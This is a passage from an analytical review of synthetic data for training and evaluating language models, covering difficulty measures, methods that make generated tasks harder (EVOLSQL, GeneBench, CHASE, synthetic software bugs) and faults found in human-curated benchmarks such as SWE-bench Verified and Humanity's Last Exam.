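variability = √[(1/T) × Σ (pₜ − confidence)²]

correctness = share of the T stages at which the correct label is the model's first choice.

If a model gives the correct label probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at three stages of training, confidence (the mean) is 0.6 and variability (the standard deviation) is 0.24. With only two possible labels, correctness is two-thirds, because the correct label gets more than half the probability at two of the three stages. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability. Hard examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model never learns them. Ambiguous examples have high variability.

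These figures measure difficulty for one learner, not complexity. An example may be easy only because the set contains many others like it.

Lago and colleagues had six open models write training sets for four language tasks. On the two classification tasks, rating sentiment on a five-point scale and identifying emotions, most of the synthetic sets were easier to learn than the human ones. On dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, the synthetic examples were much harder, probably because their quality was poor. The models often produced impossible structures, and the researchers had to repair about 28% of the output.

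Asking for harder examples didn't reliably produce them. None of the four prompts tested shifted the maps consistently, including the last, which contained easy, hard and ambiguous human examples and an instruction to generate ambiguous ones.

They then trained a larger model on each full set and on selected thirds of each set. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on the human-written sentiment test.

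| Training examples | Human | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.1 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| Random third | 54.2 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Third with highest confidence | 56.5 | 17.6 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 19.9 |
| Third with highest correctness | 59.3 | 39.0 | 38.3 | 35.5 | 42.4 |

Models trained on only the easiest human examples scored nearly as well as those trained on the full human set, but models trained on the synthetic examples with the highest confidence often scored much lower. Some of these low scores look like the result of failed training runs. Both models that scored 17.6% on this test scored exactly 20.0% on a second test with five labels, which is what a model would score if it gave every review the same label and the labels were equally common.

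The gap of at least 15 points between the full sets is more reliable. Human data still led by 13 points or more on Yelp reviews, so the gap isn't just a result of testing on the dataset that supplied the human examples.

Easiness alone doesn't seem to explain that gap, because training on the hardest synthetic examples had no consistent benefit. Training on the hardest third of the human data also worked poorly, giving an accuracy of 30–33% depending on the measure. The generators may have used the five-point scale differently from human annotators, which would lower accuracy at any level of difficulty.

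### Adjusting difficulty to the learner

Difficulty matters more directly in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The common method GRPO compares each attempt with the average for that question, so a question that the model always or never answers correctly teaches it nothing. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is

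1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model attempts a question eight times, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% when its pass rate is 50%, but only 34% when its pass rate is 95%. Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same question learns nothing when they all score the same, so a set of very easy questions wastes most of the training.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, adjusted the difficulty of their questions to avoid this. They gave GPT-4o a task description and relevant passages, and had it write 500 questions with answers. Qwen2.5-7B, the model to be trained, attempted them all. GPT-4o then wrote harder versions of the questions Qwen had solved and easier versions of those it had failed. The researchers trained Qwen on 500 questions from the combined pool that it solved only occasionally.

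They checked the adjustment by giving Qwen 64 attempts at each question. Before the adjustment, most of the medical questions (MedQA) and logic questions (LogiQA) were too easy, and the arithmetic set (GSM8K) had few questions of medium difficulty. Afterwards, the pass rates were more evenly spread and closer to those of the human datasets.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the original tests. All the trained models used reinforcement learning.

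| Test | Before training | 500 synthetic, no adjustment | 500 synthetic, adjusted | 500 human | Full human set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| MATH | 63.0 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| LogiQA | 42.5 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| MedQA | 53.0 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 61.4 |

Models trained on the adjusted synthetic data matched models trained on the same number of human examples on three of the four tests. The adjustment raised scores by 1.0 to 3.2 points, but difficulty may not account for all of the gain. Without the rewritten versions, the pool would hold only the original 500 questions, and the researchers would need to generate more before they could select among them.

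Showing GPT-4o 100 human examples raised the GSM8K score by only 0.4 points but the MedQA score by 2.6. These examples guided the generator and did not replace synthetic ones in the training set, so the result doesn't conflict with the benefit Ashok and May found from 125 human examples.

The generated questions were also more varied than the human ones in length and meaning, the opposite of what Schaffelder and Gatt found for responses. Guo and colleagues designed their method to produce variety by supplying different passages and a general description of the task's pattern. Some of the variety comes from off-topic questions. For example, one question generated for school algebra is about characteristic classes of fibre bundles, a topic in graduate-level topology.

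The near-tie between human and synthetic data may be due as much to the model as to the data. When the researchers replaced Qwen with the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, neither kind of data improved the model's reasoning. If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens skills that a model already has, the training questions need to be suitably difficult but may not need to contain much new material. Teaching a new skill could depend more on the data's complexity. The fine-tuning experiment on deep command-line tasks can't confirm this, because it didn't compare them with shallow ones.

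### When training and testing share a source

All of these comparisons would be misleading if the test had the same weaknesses as the training data. Suppose a generator writes only one-step questions, and a developer trains one model on them and another on human-written questions that often need two steps. On new questions from the same generator, the first model may do as well as the second or better. Its score doesn't reflect its inability to combine two facts, because none of the questions require combining them.

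The router of Liu and colleagues shows a related problem, in which training and testing share a judge. They trained it in two ways, on 17,880 synthetic question-answer pairs from GPT-4.1 or on examples from the same four datasets as the test questions. The router's score for each query is

utility = w × performance − (1 − w) × cost,

added up for three values of w that put different weight on performance. For the synthetic pairs, GPT-4.1 nano judged how well each candidate model had answered. The researchers scored the final test twice, once with conventional measures (accuracy and F1) and once with the same GPT-4.1 nano judge. For the second test, the router with training examples from the test datasets also learned from that judge's scores.

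| Router | Conventional measures | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, no training | 0.491 | 0.619 |
| Synthetic training data | 0.527 | 0.655 |
| Training data from the test datasets | 0.593 | 0.673 |

Training on synthetic data achieved about 36% of the other training data's improvement over the simple rule when scored by conventional measures, and about 66% when scored by the model judge. The test questions were the same, so synthetic data looked like a much closer substitute when the judge that had scored its training answers also scored the test.

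The smaller gap could be the more accurate one. Liu and colleagues argue that the judge's scores are closer to human preferences, since conventional scoring can mark a correct arithmetic answer wrong because of its formatting. But the judge may also reward traits that people don't value, such as a particular style or length, and a router trained on its scores would then learn to favour models with those traits.

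When no human test is available, a developer can still test on data from other generators. *RoSE* (2025) chooses a generator this way, by training a small model on each generator's examples and testing it on examples from all the others. On human-labelled tests, models trained on the chosen generators' data scored within 0.76 percentage points of those trained on the best available data. None of the other measures the study tried correlated positively with those scores. This method can't reveal a weakness that all the generators share, such as a lack of questions that need several steps.

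An independent human test could show how much of synthetic training's apparent success is real. For the router, people would rate answers to real users' queries without knowing which router had chosen the model. If their ratings agreed with the judge's, synthetic training would be nearly as good as it looks, but if they agreed with the conventional measures, much of its apparent success would come from using the same judge for training and testing.

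## Can better generation methods produce harder and more realistic examples?

Better generation methods can make items much harder. There is less evidence that the harder items resemble real work, because solvers also fail items that are faulty, cluttered or strange. The methods differ mainly in how they add complexity. Some rewrite an existing item, some build a problem around a known answer, and some imitate the way real faults arise. Developers can also generate many items and keep the ones that solvers fail.

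### Rewriting simple items into complex ones

Evol-Instruct started much of this work. A model takes an existing instruction, writes a more complex version and then answers it. For example, it might add a second discount and a sales tax to a problem about one discount. Developers train weaker models on the results, and some wrong answers do little harm in training.

The method works less well for tests, because the generator also has to solve the harder problems it writes. If it can't solve one, the reference answer is wrong, so the only usable problems are those within its ability. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, found both weaknesses when they adapted Evol-Instruct to school arithmetic. Of the 100 generated problems they read, 34 were ambiguous or had faulty reasoning or answers. The problems weren't hard either,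 since three leading models of 2024 scored 83–89%. Those scores probably exclude the faulty problems, because a model could hardly reach 89% if a third of the problems were unsound.

An instruction to make something "more complex" also doesn't specify what to add. *EVOLSQL* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave its generator a list of specific changes. The task, text-to-SQL, is to turn a question in ordinary language into a query in the database language SQL, given a description of the database. Software can represent a query as a tree, count its parts and run it, so complexity and errors are easier to detect than in ordinary text.

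They started from BIRD, a human-annotated dataset with 9,428 training examples. In the first stage, a model read an example and wrote a new question and query, preferably about tables that the existing examples neglected. The pipeline ran each query, gave the model the output or error message so that it could make corrections, and kept the query only if it ran and returned something. In the second stage, the model made the queries more complex over two rounds, using six operations:

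- wrap a column in a function, such as an average
- replace a simple expression with a more complex operator
- add a condition
- bring in another table
- replace a fixed value with a subquery that computes it
- combine two queries, for example by keeping only the rows that both return

A generator left to choose for itself would tend to add conditions, which is easy. Pan and colleagues therefore ranked the operations for each query by

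utility = feasibility × (target share / share so far),

where a model judges the feasibility, and the shares refer to how often each operation should occur in the dataset and how often it has occurred. An operation that is already twice as common as intended has its utility halved.

Finally, another model attempted every question several times. An item stayed in the dataset only if at least one attempt gave the same result as the reference query. The table shows averages per query.

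| Data | Examples | Tables | Joins | Functions | Subqueries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, human-annotated | 9,428 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| New questions | 52,859 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| First round of operations | 51,646 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Second round of operations | 24,763 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 1.3 |

Some of this growth clearly adds complexity in the form of dependent steps. When a subquery replaces a fixed value, the outer query can't be right unless the inner one is.

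A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140,000 examples, made up of these data and the original human examples, answered 65.1% of BIRD's development questions correctly. OmniSQL-7B, trained on 2.5 million synthetic examples, scored 63.9%. But the smaller dataset has an advantage on BIRD because all its synthetic examples use BIRD's training databases. On the test set of Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark, OmniSQL-7B scored higher, at 87.9% versus 86.1%.

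The added complexity also accounts for less of the improvement than the new questions do. When Pan and colleagues left out the two rounds of operations, the BIRD score fell by 2.4 points, and it fell by another 5.3 when they left out the new questions as well. Some of the 2.4-point drop may also come from having less data, because leaving out the two rounds removed 59% of the synthetic examples.

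A query can return the right result by coincidence even though its logic doesn't match the question, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors remain. The counts also don't show whether anyone would ask the questions, since an analyst may never need an answer that takes six tables and seven functions.

### Adding complexity to a program without changing what it does

*Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents GeneBench, a tool that makes Python programs from existing benchmarks more complex without changing their behaviour. The original tests therefore still apply, which avoids the problem of wrong reference answers.

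It measures complexity with seven counts:

- cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent routes through the program
- compound conditions, such as "if a and not b"
- levels of nesting in loops and conditions
- advanced structures, such as threads, recursive functions and decorators (wrappers that can change how a function behaves)
- calls to outside libraries
- dependencies between classes
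- dependencies within a class

Cyclomatic complexity is calculated from a diagram of the order in which parts of the program can run. If the diagram has N points, E arrows between them and P separate pieces, the complexity is E − N + 2P.

To combine the counts, the researchers compare each one with its average in the faulty classes of SWE-bench, the benchmark built from real repository issues. If Cᵢ is a program's count and Tᵢ is the SWE-bench average, then

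relative complexity = (1/7) × Σ min(Cᵢ / Tᵢ, 1).

A score of 1 means the program reaches the SWE-bench average on all seven measures. The programs in four well-known benchmarks averaged 0.08, and none had any dependencies between classes.

GeneBench raises this score with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly changes candidates and keeps the best. It uses 22 operators, or types of code change, which the researchers designed after a month of reading code from 100 popular Python projects. Twelve change the structure, for instance by adding a nested loop or moving code into a new file. Eight add library calls, and two rename identifiers. In each round, the tool applies operators at random places and has a language model choose natural names. It then discards any version that fails the original tests, has a lower style score than the original program, or is too hard to read.

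The readability rule uses 13 measures, including length, number of variables, depth of nesting and how unpredictable the text is. A version fails if any measure reaches the SWE-bench average. This stops the search from nesting ten loops inside one another, which would be complex but unlike anything developers write. The tool selects the versions with the best trade-offs between complexity and readability, then carries the most complex fifth of them into the next round. It runs for up to an hour and outputs the most complex version.

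Thirteen models attempted four kinds of task on the original and rewritten versions of 714 programs. The table shows their average scores in percent. The last column is the average relative drop, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% drop.

| Task | Source | Original | Rewritten | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the input from the output | CRUXEval | 56.7 | 49.6 | 14.9 |
| Work out the output from the input | CRUXEval | 57.2 | 46.2 | 23.6 |
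| Translate Python into Java | Avatar | 43.5 | 21.7 | 60.5 |
| Repair a bug in a function | HumanEval | 66.4 | 45.3 | 35.8 |
| Repair a bug in a class | ClassEval | 32.1 | 20.6 | 41.5 |

The relative drop in scores averages 35.2%, but the absolute drop averages only 14.5 points. Weak models inflate the relative figure. One fell from 4.8% to 0.8% in translation, a relative drop of 83%. DeepSeek-R1, one of two reasoning models in the study, had an average relative drop of just 7.3%, so the rewritten programs may lower current models' scores even less.

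#### Do the rewrites add real demands?

The example that Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand print suggests that many of the additions do nothing. The original function trims characters from the front of a text and capitalises the last one. In the rewritten version:

- a decorator passes the function's result along unchanged
- a second thread does part of the work while the main program waits for it, so nothing runs in parallel
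- a helper function in another file capitalises the last character
- the program runs a statistical test on two fixed lists of numbers and ignores the result
- the helper shuffles another fixed list and ignores that result too

The new version is 20 times as complex by GeneBench's measure, but the answer still depends on the same few operations on the text. A solver has to follow the text through the thread and into the other file, which adds some real steps, but can ignore the statistical test and the shuffling.

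The complexity score counts these additions whether or not they affect the result. Enough pointless library calls could raise a program's score by 0.14, a seventh of the scale. The average score across the four benchmarks rose by 0.13, from 0.08 to 0.21. The structural operators contributed more to that increase than library calls did, but the example shows that structural additions can also have no effect on the result. The readability rule doesn't catch pointless additions either. The rewritten example scores 9.62 out of 10 on a style checker, slightly higher than a sample of real code from an astronomy project.

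If the additions were mostly inert, strong models should be able to ignore them when predicting a program's output. The results fit this, as DeepSeek-R1's score on that task fell only from 98.5% to 97.0%, and GPT-4o's from 88.5% to 84.5%.

Translation is different because even inert code has to be translated. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.6% to 72.8% on this task and GPT-4o from 73.2% to 41.2%. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand point out that the solver has to find Java equivalents for Python features such as decorators. The tests check only the results, so a translator could leave out the idle statistical test and still pass. A faithful translator would look for a Java library that does the same thing and might get it wrong. Finding equivalents is a real skill, but it has little to do with how many steps the original problem takes.

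Some of the difficulty seems to come from unfamiliarity. Before fine-tuning, two models had relative drops of 48% and 36%. After the researchers fine-tuned them on about 106,000 rewritten programs, including other versions of the test programs, the remaining drop averaged 17%. Deleting the idle lines from the rewritten programs and running the solvers again would test whether those lines caused the drop.

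### Building outward from a known answer

Patel and colleagues designed a method, CHASE, to produce problems that the generator might be unable to solve. It starts with an answer and then hides the parts of the solution in a larger problem.

The mathematics version starts with an existing word problem, such as one whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. GPT-4o mini writes a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, and asks how many Jill has. The pipeline deletes the first question and joins the rest, so the solver has to work out that Jack has 4 pens before it can work out that Jill has 12. The new problem is then extended in the same way. The final problems have 3.5 linked steps on average and at most eight.

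Two other models solve each continuation as a separate short problem, and the pipeline discards it if either gets a different answer. None of the models has to solve the whole chain, where small errors would compound, so the final problem can be harder than any of them could reliably solve.

To create questions about documents, GPT-4o first invents a person with a question, such as a student who wants to refuse a rent increase, and an answer with several points. It then spreads these points across different documents and adds other documents that answer similar but irrelevant questions. The average item has 3.3 relevant documents and 7.7 irrelevant ones. For programming, the generator writes a function that calls at least four of ten existing helper functions, then mixes those helpers with 100 others. The solver sees the helpers and a description of the function, and must write it.

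The table compares CHASE with direct prompting, which for mathematics was the adapted Evol-Instruct. Scores are in percent.

| Solver | Documents, direct | Documents, CHASE | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 55.3 | 88.9 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 36.1 | 82.5 | 64.2 |

The best of 15 models averaged 38.2% on the programming tasks. These models all date from 2024, and current ones would presumably do much better.

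CHASE also produced far fewer faulty items than direct prompting. Patel and colleagues found errors in 7 of 100 mathematics problems, 6 of 100 document questions and 3 of 100 programming tasks. The programming check was lenient, since they checked only whether the reference program was an attempt at the described task.

Every link in a CHASE mathematics problem affects the answer, unlike the idle code in GeneBench's example. The document questions are a less clear case. The grader marks an answer wrong if it misses one point or includes anything irrelevant, so some low scores may reflect long answers. Scores also fell steadily as Patel and colleagues added more irrelevant documents, although the questions and the facts needed to answer them stayed the same. An item can therefore become harder without requiring more reasoning.

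Irrelevant material is realistic, since people search through it at work every day, but other features of the items are less natural. Developers rarely need a function designed just to call four helpers from a random selection of ten, and Patel and colleagues concede that some items are awkwardly worded and hard to follow.

### Taking the complexity from real software

The complexity of invented problems depends on the generator's criteria for difficulty. Real software bugs, however, are documented, and several teams have tried to generate bugs that resemble them.

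The usual way to make a synthetic bug is to damage working code until a test fails. SWE-smith, which generated 50,000 programming tasks, does this partly with fixed rules and partly by having a model rewrite single functions. Baidu's Qianfan Team (2026), in *SWE-Hub*, argues that such bugs are too local. The damage tends to be close to where the test fails, and the bug's description often reveals the cause. In real projects, a change in one component can break another that implicitly relied on it, and the person who reports the problem usually knows only the symptoms.

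SWE-Hub uses two agents to imitate real bugs and bug reports. The first looks for code that many other parts of the project use and picks a plausible reason to change it, such as making it faster. It then rewrites the code in a way that breaks an unstated assumption elsewhere, for example about the order of results. The second agent writes a bug report that describes the symptoms and how to reproduce them. A filter rejects reports that name the faulty function or suggest a fix.

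The pipeline keeps a bug only if it makes a previously passing test fail. As the Qianfan Team acknowledges, this loses the bugs that existing tests don't cover, which may be the most serious and subtle ones.

#### Bugs made by accident

The bugs in SWE-Hub are still deliberate. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an agent cause bugs by accident. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a working project and told it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. Whenever the agent broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug and had a model write a bug report from the test's output. For comparison, they told the same agent to insert bugs on purpose.

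The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 fixed each kind of bug and the average size of the difference between the working and faulty code. The agent software was the same throughout.

| Source of bugs | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Files changed | Net lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 66.9% | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 1.2 | −3.2 |
| Inserted on purpose | 54.6% | 1.3 | 12.4 |
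| Caused by accident | 41.4% | 4.2 | 415.9 |

GPT-5 also had the most trouble with the accidental bugs, but GPT-4o fixed more of them (18.5%) than of the deliberate ones (13.4%).

Sonwane and colleagues argue that accidental bugs are more realistic because, when a model sorted the bugs by type, the mix was similar to that of real bugs. Deliberate bugs fell mostly into a few types. But accidental bugs are the least realistic in size. They come with a whole new feature, so the change is about 11 times as long, in tokens, as in SWE-bench Verified. The mistake itself may be small, but the solver has to find it in hundreds of lines of new code.

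Accidental bugs were slightly better for training. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,600 successful repairs of existing bugs, then on 1,200 more from a single source. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9% to 51.9% with accidental bugs, 50.7% with bugs recovered from real code changes and 50.5% with SWE-smith bugs, but did not improve with deliberate bugs. The 1.2-point lead over recovered bugs equals six of the test's 500 tasks. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same fine-tuning on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

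The method also depends on agents making mistakes. As Sonwane and colleagues note, it will produce fewer bugs as agents become more careful.

#### Learning from past repairs

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real repairs as its source. When a developer fixes a bug, the project's history contains the code from before and after the fix. Reversing the repair shows how to turn working code into code with a realistic bug.

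The researchers started with more than 134,000 repairs. They removed incomplete or trivial changes, along with any from projects in SWE-bench Verified, then balanced the types of bug, which left 13,407 repairs from 688 projects. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a correct file and write a change that would break it. In a second version, the trained model describes the change in words and another model makes it. This other model receives the description as an ordinary editing request and isn't told that the result will be a bug. In both versions, the change must cause at least one previously passing test to fail, and a model then writes the bug report.

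To compare methods, they used each one to create bugs in the same files involved in the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also included DeepSWE, a set of long tasks written by experts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four solvers completed.

| Source of tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
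| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 24.3 | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Model told to insert a bug | 79.9 | 35.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Model told to rewrite a function | 67.8 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| BugPilot's accidental bugs | 58.6 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| SWE-at-Scale, direct change | 48.5 | 31.7 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale, description first | 33.2 | 16.8 | 35.3 | 37.0 |

The version that describes the change first produced the hardest tasks for every solver, and it yielded a usable bug for 94% of the files within five attempts. The comparison with BugPilot is weak because all four of BugPilot's scores are multiples of 1/29, which suggests that it produced only about 29 usable tasks. BugPilot also used 2.29 million tokens per task, compared with about 17,000 for SWE-at-Scale's direct version.

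Training on real repairs made the bugs more varied. The researchers generated 200 changes for each of 50 files and measured the variety of bug types in each file by entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of usable bugs of type k. The average was 2.06 bits for SWE-at-Scale's direct version and 1.22 for a larger model told to insert bugs. That is as varied as about four equally common types (2^2.06) compared with just over two (2^1.22). Raising the sampling temperature helped only up to a point. Between 0.6 and 1.0 the variety fell again, and at 1.0 only 23% of the changes were usable.

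It is harder to explain why solvers that complete more than 90% of the real tasks fail most of the synthetic ones in the same files. The synthetic changes are only slightly larger, at about 19 lines compared with 14. Solvers may remember the real issues, which have been public for years. The synthetic bug reports may also leave out something the solver needs. People checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks for clarity and solvability, whereas the synthetic tasks were manually checked for trivial code changes. Faulty synthetic tasks could therefore account for some of the low pass rate.

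SWE-at-Scale also breaks one file at a time, so it can't produce the coordinated changes across several components that SWE-Hub is meant to create. The segment-by-segment generator for command-line tasks learns how unfamiliar software behaves by using it, which neither SWE-at-Scale nor SWE-Hub does.

### Keeping the items that solvers fail

A developer can also make a test harder without improving the generator, by discarding items that solvers get right. CHASE did this as a last step. Its mathematics pipeline produced about 1,500 problems, and Patel and colleagues then threw out roughly 75% of those that GPT-4o mini could solve, which left 500. If s is the number it could solve, then

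1,500 − 0.75s = 500,

so s is about 1,333. GPT-4o mini could therefore solve nearly nine in ten of the original problems, and much of the final test's difficulty comes from the filter. Building problems outward still made a difference, because the researchers filtered the directly prompted problems in the same proportion and those remained easier.

With this kind of filter, the developer more or less chooses the score. Suppose the developer keeps all 167 unsolved problems and a share k of the solved ones. The share of the final test that GPT-4o mini had already solved is

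1,333k / (1,333k + 167).

The expected score is 89% if the developer keeps every problem, 67% at CHASE's rate (k = 0.25) and 29% if k is 0.05. GPT-4o mini scored 48.4% on the final test, below the expected 67%, presumably because it didn't solve the same problems every time. These figures don't measure how often the model would fail at the arithmetic people do in their work, because the filter determined the mix of problems.

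The filter also biases the comparison against the model it uses. It removes many of the questions that GPT-4o mini answers correctly, but fewer of those that a model with different strengths answers correctly. DROP's human-written questions have the same bias against BiDAF, the older reading model. Filtering with several models that aren't in the comparison would reduce this bias, but faulty items would still be more likely to pass the filter.

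Rewriting questions gives a developer more control than discarding them. Guo and colleagues used rewriting to bring the pass rates of their training questions closer to those of human-written ones. In a test, similar pass rates wouldn't guarantee that the two sets of questions require the same skills.

### Do the harder items resemble real work?

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand tested this by comparing GeneBench with real bugs. They had the same 13 models attempt 94 small bug fixes selected from SWE-bench. The models succeeded on 17.6% on average, close to their 20.6% on the rewritten classes. The researchers conclude that GeneBench can indicate how models would perform on real software.

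The averages hide large differences in both directions, as these percentages show.

| Model | Bugs in rewritten classes | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 38.0 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (instruction-tuned) | 29.0 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| o4-mini | 35.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0 | 47.9 |
| Average of all 13 models | 20.6 | 17.6 |

Choosing between DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-4o by their results on the rewritten classes would mean picking the model that fixes less than a quarter as many real bugs. On bugs in the rewritten functions, the average was 45.3%, so even the average differs from the one on real bugs. The set-up may explain some of the mismatch, because the real tasks required models to find the fault from an issue report, whereas the rewritten programs came with a specification and failing tests.

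Chen, Zhang and colleagues had three software engineers compare each synthetic bug and its report with a real one from the same context and choose the one they would be more likely to meet in practice. The engineers chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale's direct version and 61.2% for the version that describes the change first.

If the engineers couldn't tell synthetic bugs from real ones, the figure would be about 50%. A higher figure probably means that the synthetic bugs look more typical, since they can't be more real than bugs that actually happened. Real projects also produce odd bugs, caused by an old workaround or a misread requirement, and an engineer might well judge those unlikely. A generator that learns the common patterns from thousands of repairs could do well in this comparison by not producing odd bugs.

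## What do people add, and where is their time best spent?

Skilled people are most useful for finding tasks in real work and for judging whether a hard task is also fair. Even so, some well-known tests curated by experts contained many faulty items. When expert time is short, experts can usually remove the most faults from a generated test by checking the items that solvers fail, because faulty items tend to be concentrated among them.

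### Tasks from people's own work

Terminal-Bench, which supplied some of the human-curated tasks in the depth audit, is an example of what experts can contribute. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes how its contributors find, write and review tasks. Most of the early tasks were problems that a contributor had needed to solve at work. The contributors were practising engineers and people with advanced degrees, and most made only one or two tasks.

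An author also has to decide what to leave out. People who assign work don't spell everything out, and a fair task can omit whatever an experienced person would know or could discover. Model reviewers sometimes misjudge this, as when one flagged an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

Human authors also misjudge difficulty. Bercovich describes authors who start with an instruction that works and delete details until models fail. The task then looks hard only because the solver lacks a fact it cannot find. If an author and a reviewer disagree about whether a detail is standard in the field, the author should cite an authority. The author can also add the detail to the instruction and run the agents again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing one missing fact.

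Reviewers can learn from failed attempts whether a task is hard for the right reason. For example, the author may expect agents to struggle with a diagnosis, but they all fail on the format of a file. The reference solution should reach the answer using only the information the solver has. If the solution to a decryption task already contains the key, it doesn't show that a solver could find the key.

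Terminal-Bench once assigned reviewers at random. These reviewers tidied the tasks but often couldn't tell whether the underlying idea was sound, so Bercovich now recommends reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have made one before. This takes a lot of time, and some tasks have taken an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours. Bercovich's essay is based on experience rather than measurements, but Bercovich's emphasis on expert judgement is consistent with the depth audit, where the authors' difficulty ratings were far more informative than pipeline labels.

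### Faults in human-curated tests

Crowdworkers often write in patterns that give the answer away. In natural language inference, a solver reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second statements for MultiNLI, a large dataset. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports that a simple classifier trained on a balanced sample of these second statements alone chose the right label 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

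Expert review doesn't guarantee a sound test. For SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

One reason was an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which was not named in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. The audit implies that at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is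 faulty.

The other reason was leakage. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name the test requires, while a better programmer without that memory would fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They considered 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. In a separate review, models investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. The combined estimate from the two reviews was that about 30% were broken.

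OpenAI traces the problem to the source material. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the issue text doesn't include. Such tests can work well for the project but be unfair to someone who solves the same issue in another way. A real issue therefore needs adapting before it becomes a good test item, and automatic selection rules don't adapt it.

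### What repair does to validity and difficulty

A large repair effort shows how much of a test's apparent difficulty can come from faulty questions and answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard, expert-written academic questions. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked each question and answer, with repeated attempts by models as further evidence. They accepted 668 items unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the items that seemed fixable, and other experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 of uncertain validity.

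The table shows percent accuracy on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer changed, because many revisions affected only the explanation.

| Model | All items, original | All items, repaired | Changed items, original | Changed items, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
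| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

For most models, the gain on the whole test is about 26% of the gain on the changed items, so those items must make up roughly 26% of the test. If x is GPT-5.2's score on the other items, then

0.26 × 14.4 + 0.74 × x = 33.4,

which gives an x of about 40%. The faulty items therefore looked much harder than the rest (14% against 40%) but were easier once experts had repaired them (52%). Some of the unchanged items may still be faulty, which would hold down the 40%.

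The faults distorted the models' scores much more than their ranking. The seven models in the main results finished in the same order before and after the repairs, apart from a tie that the repairs broke.

Models helped with the repairs by checking answers and proposing corrections. If experts relied on those proposals, the new answer key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, which could have inflated the gains.

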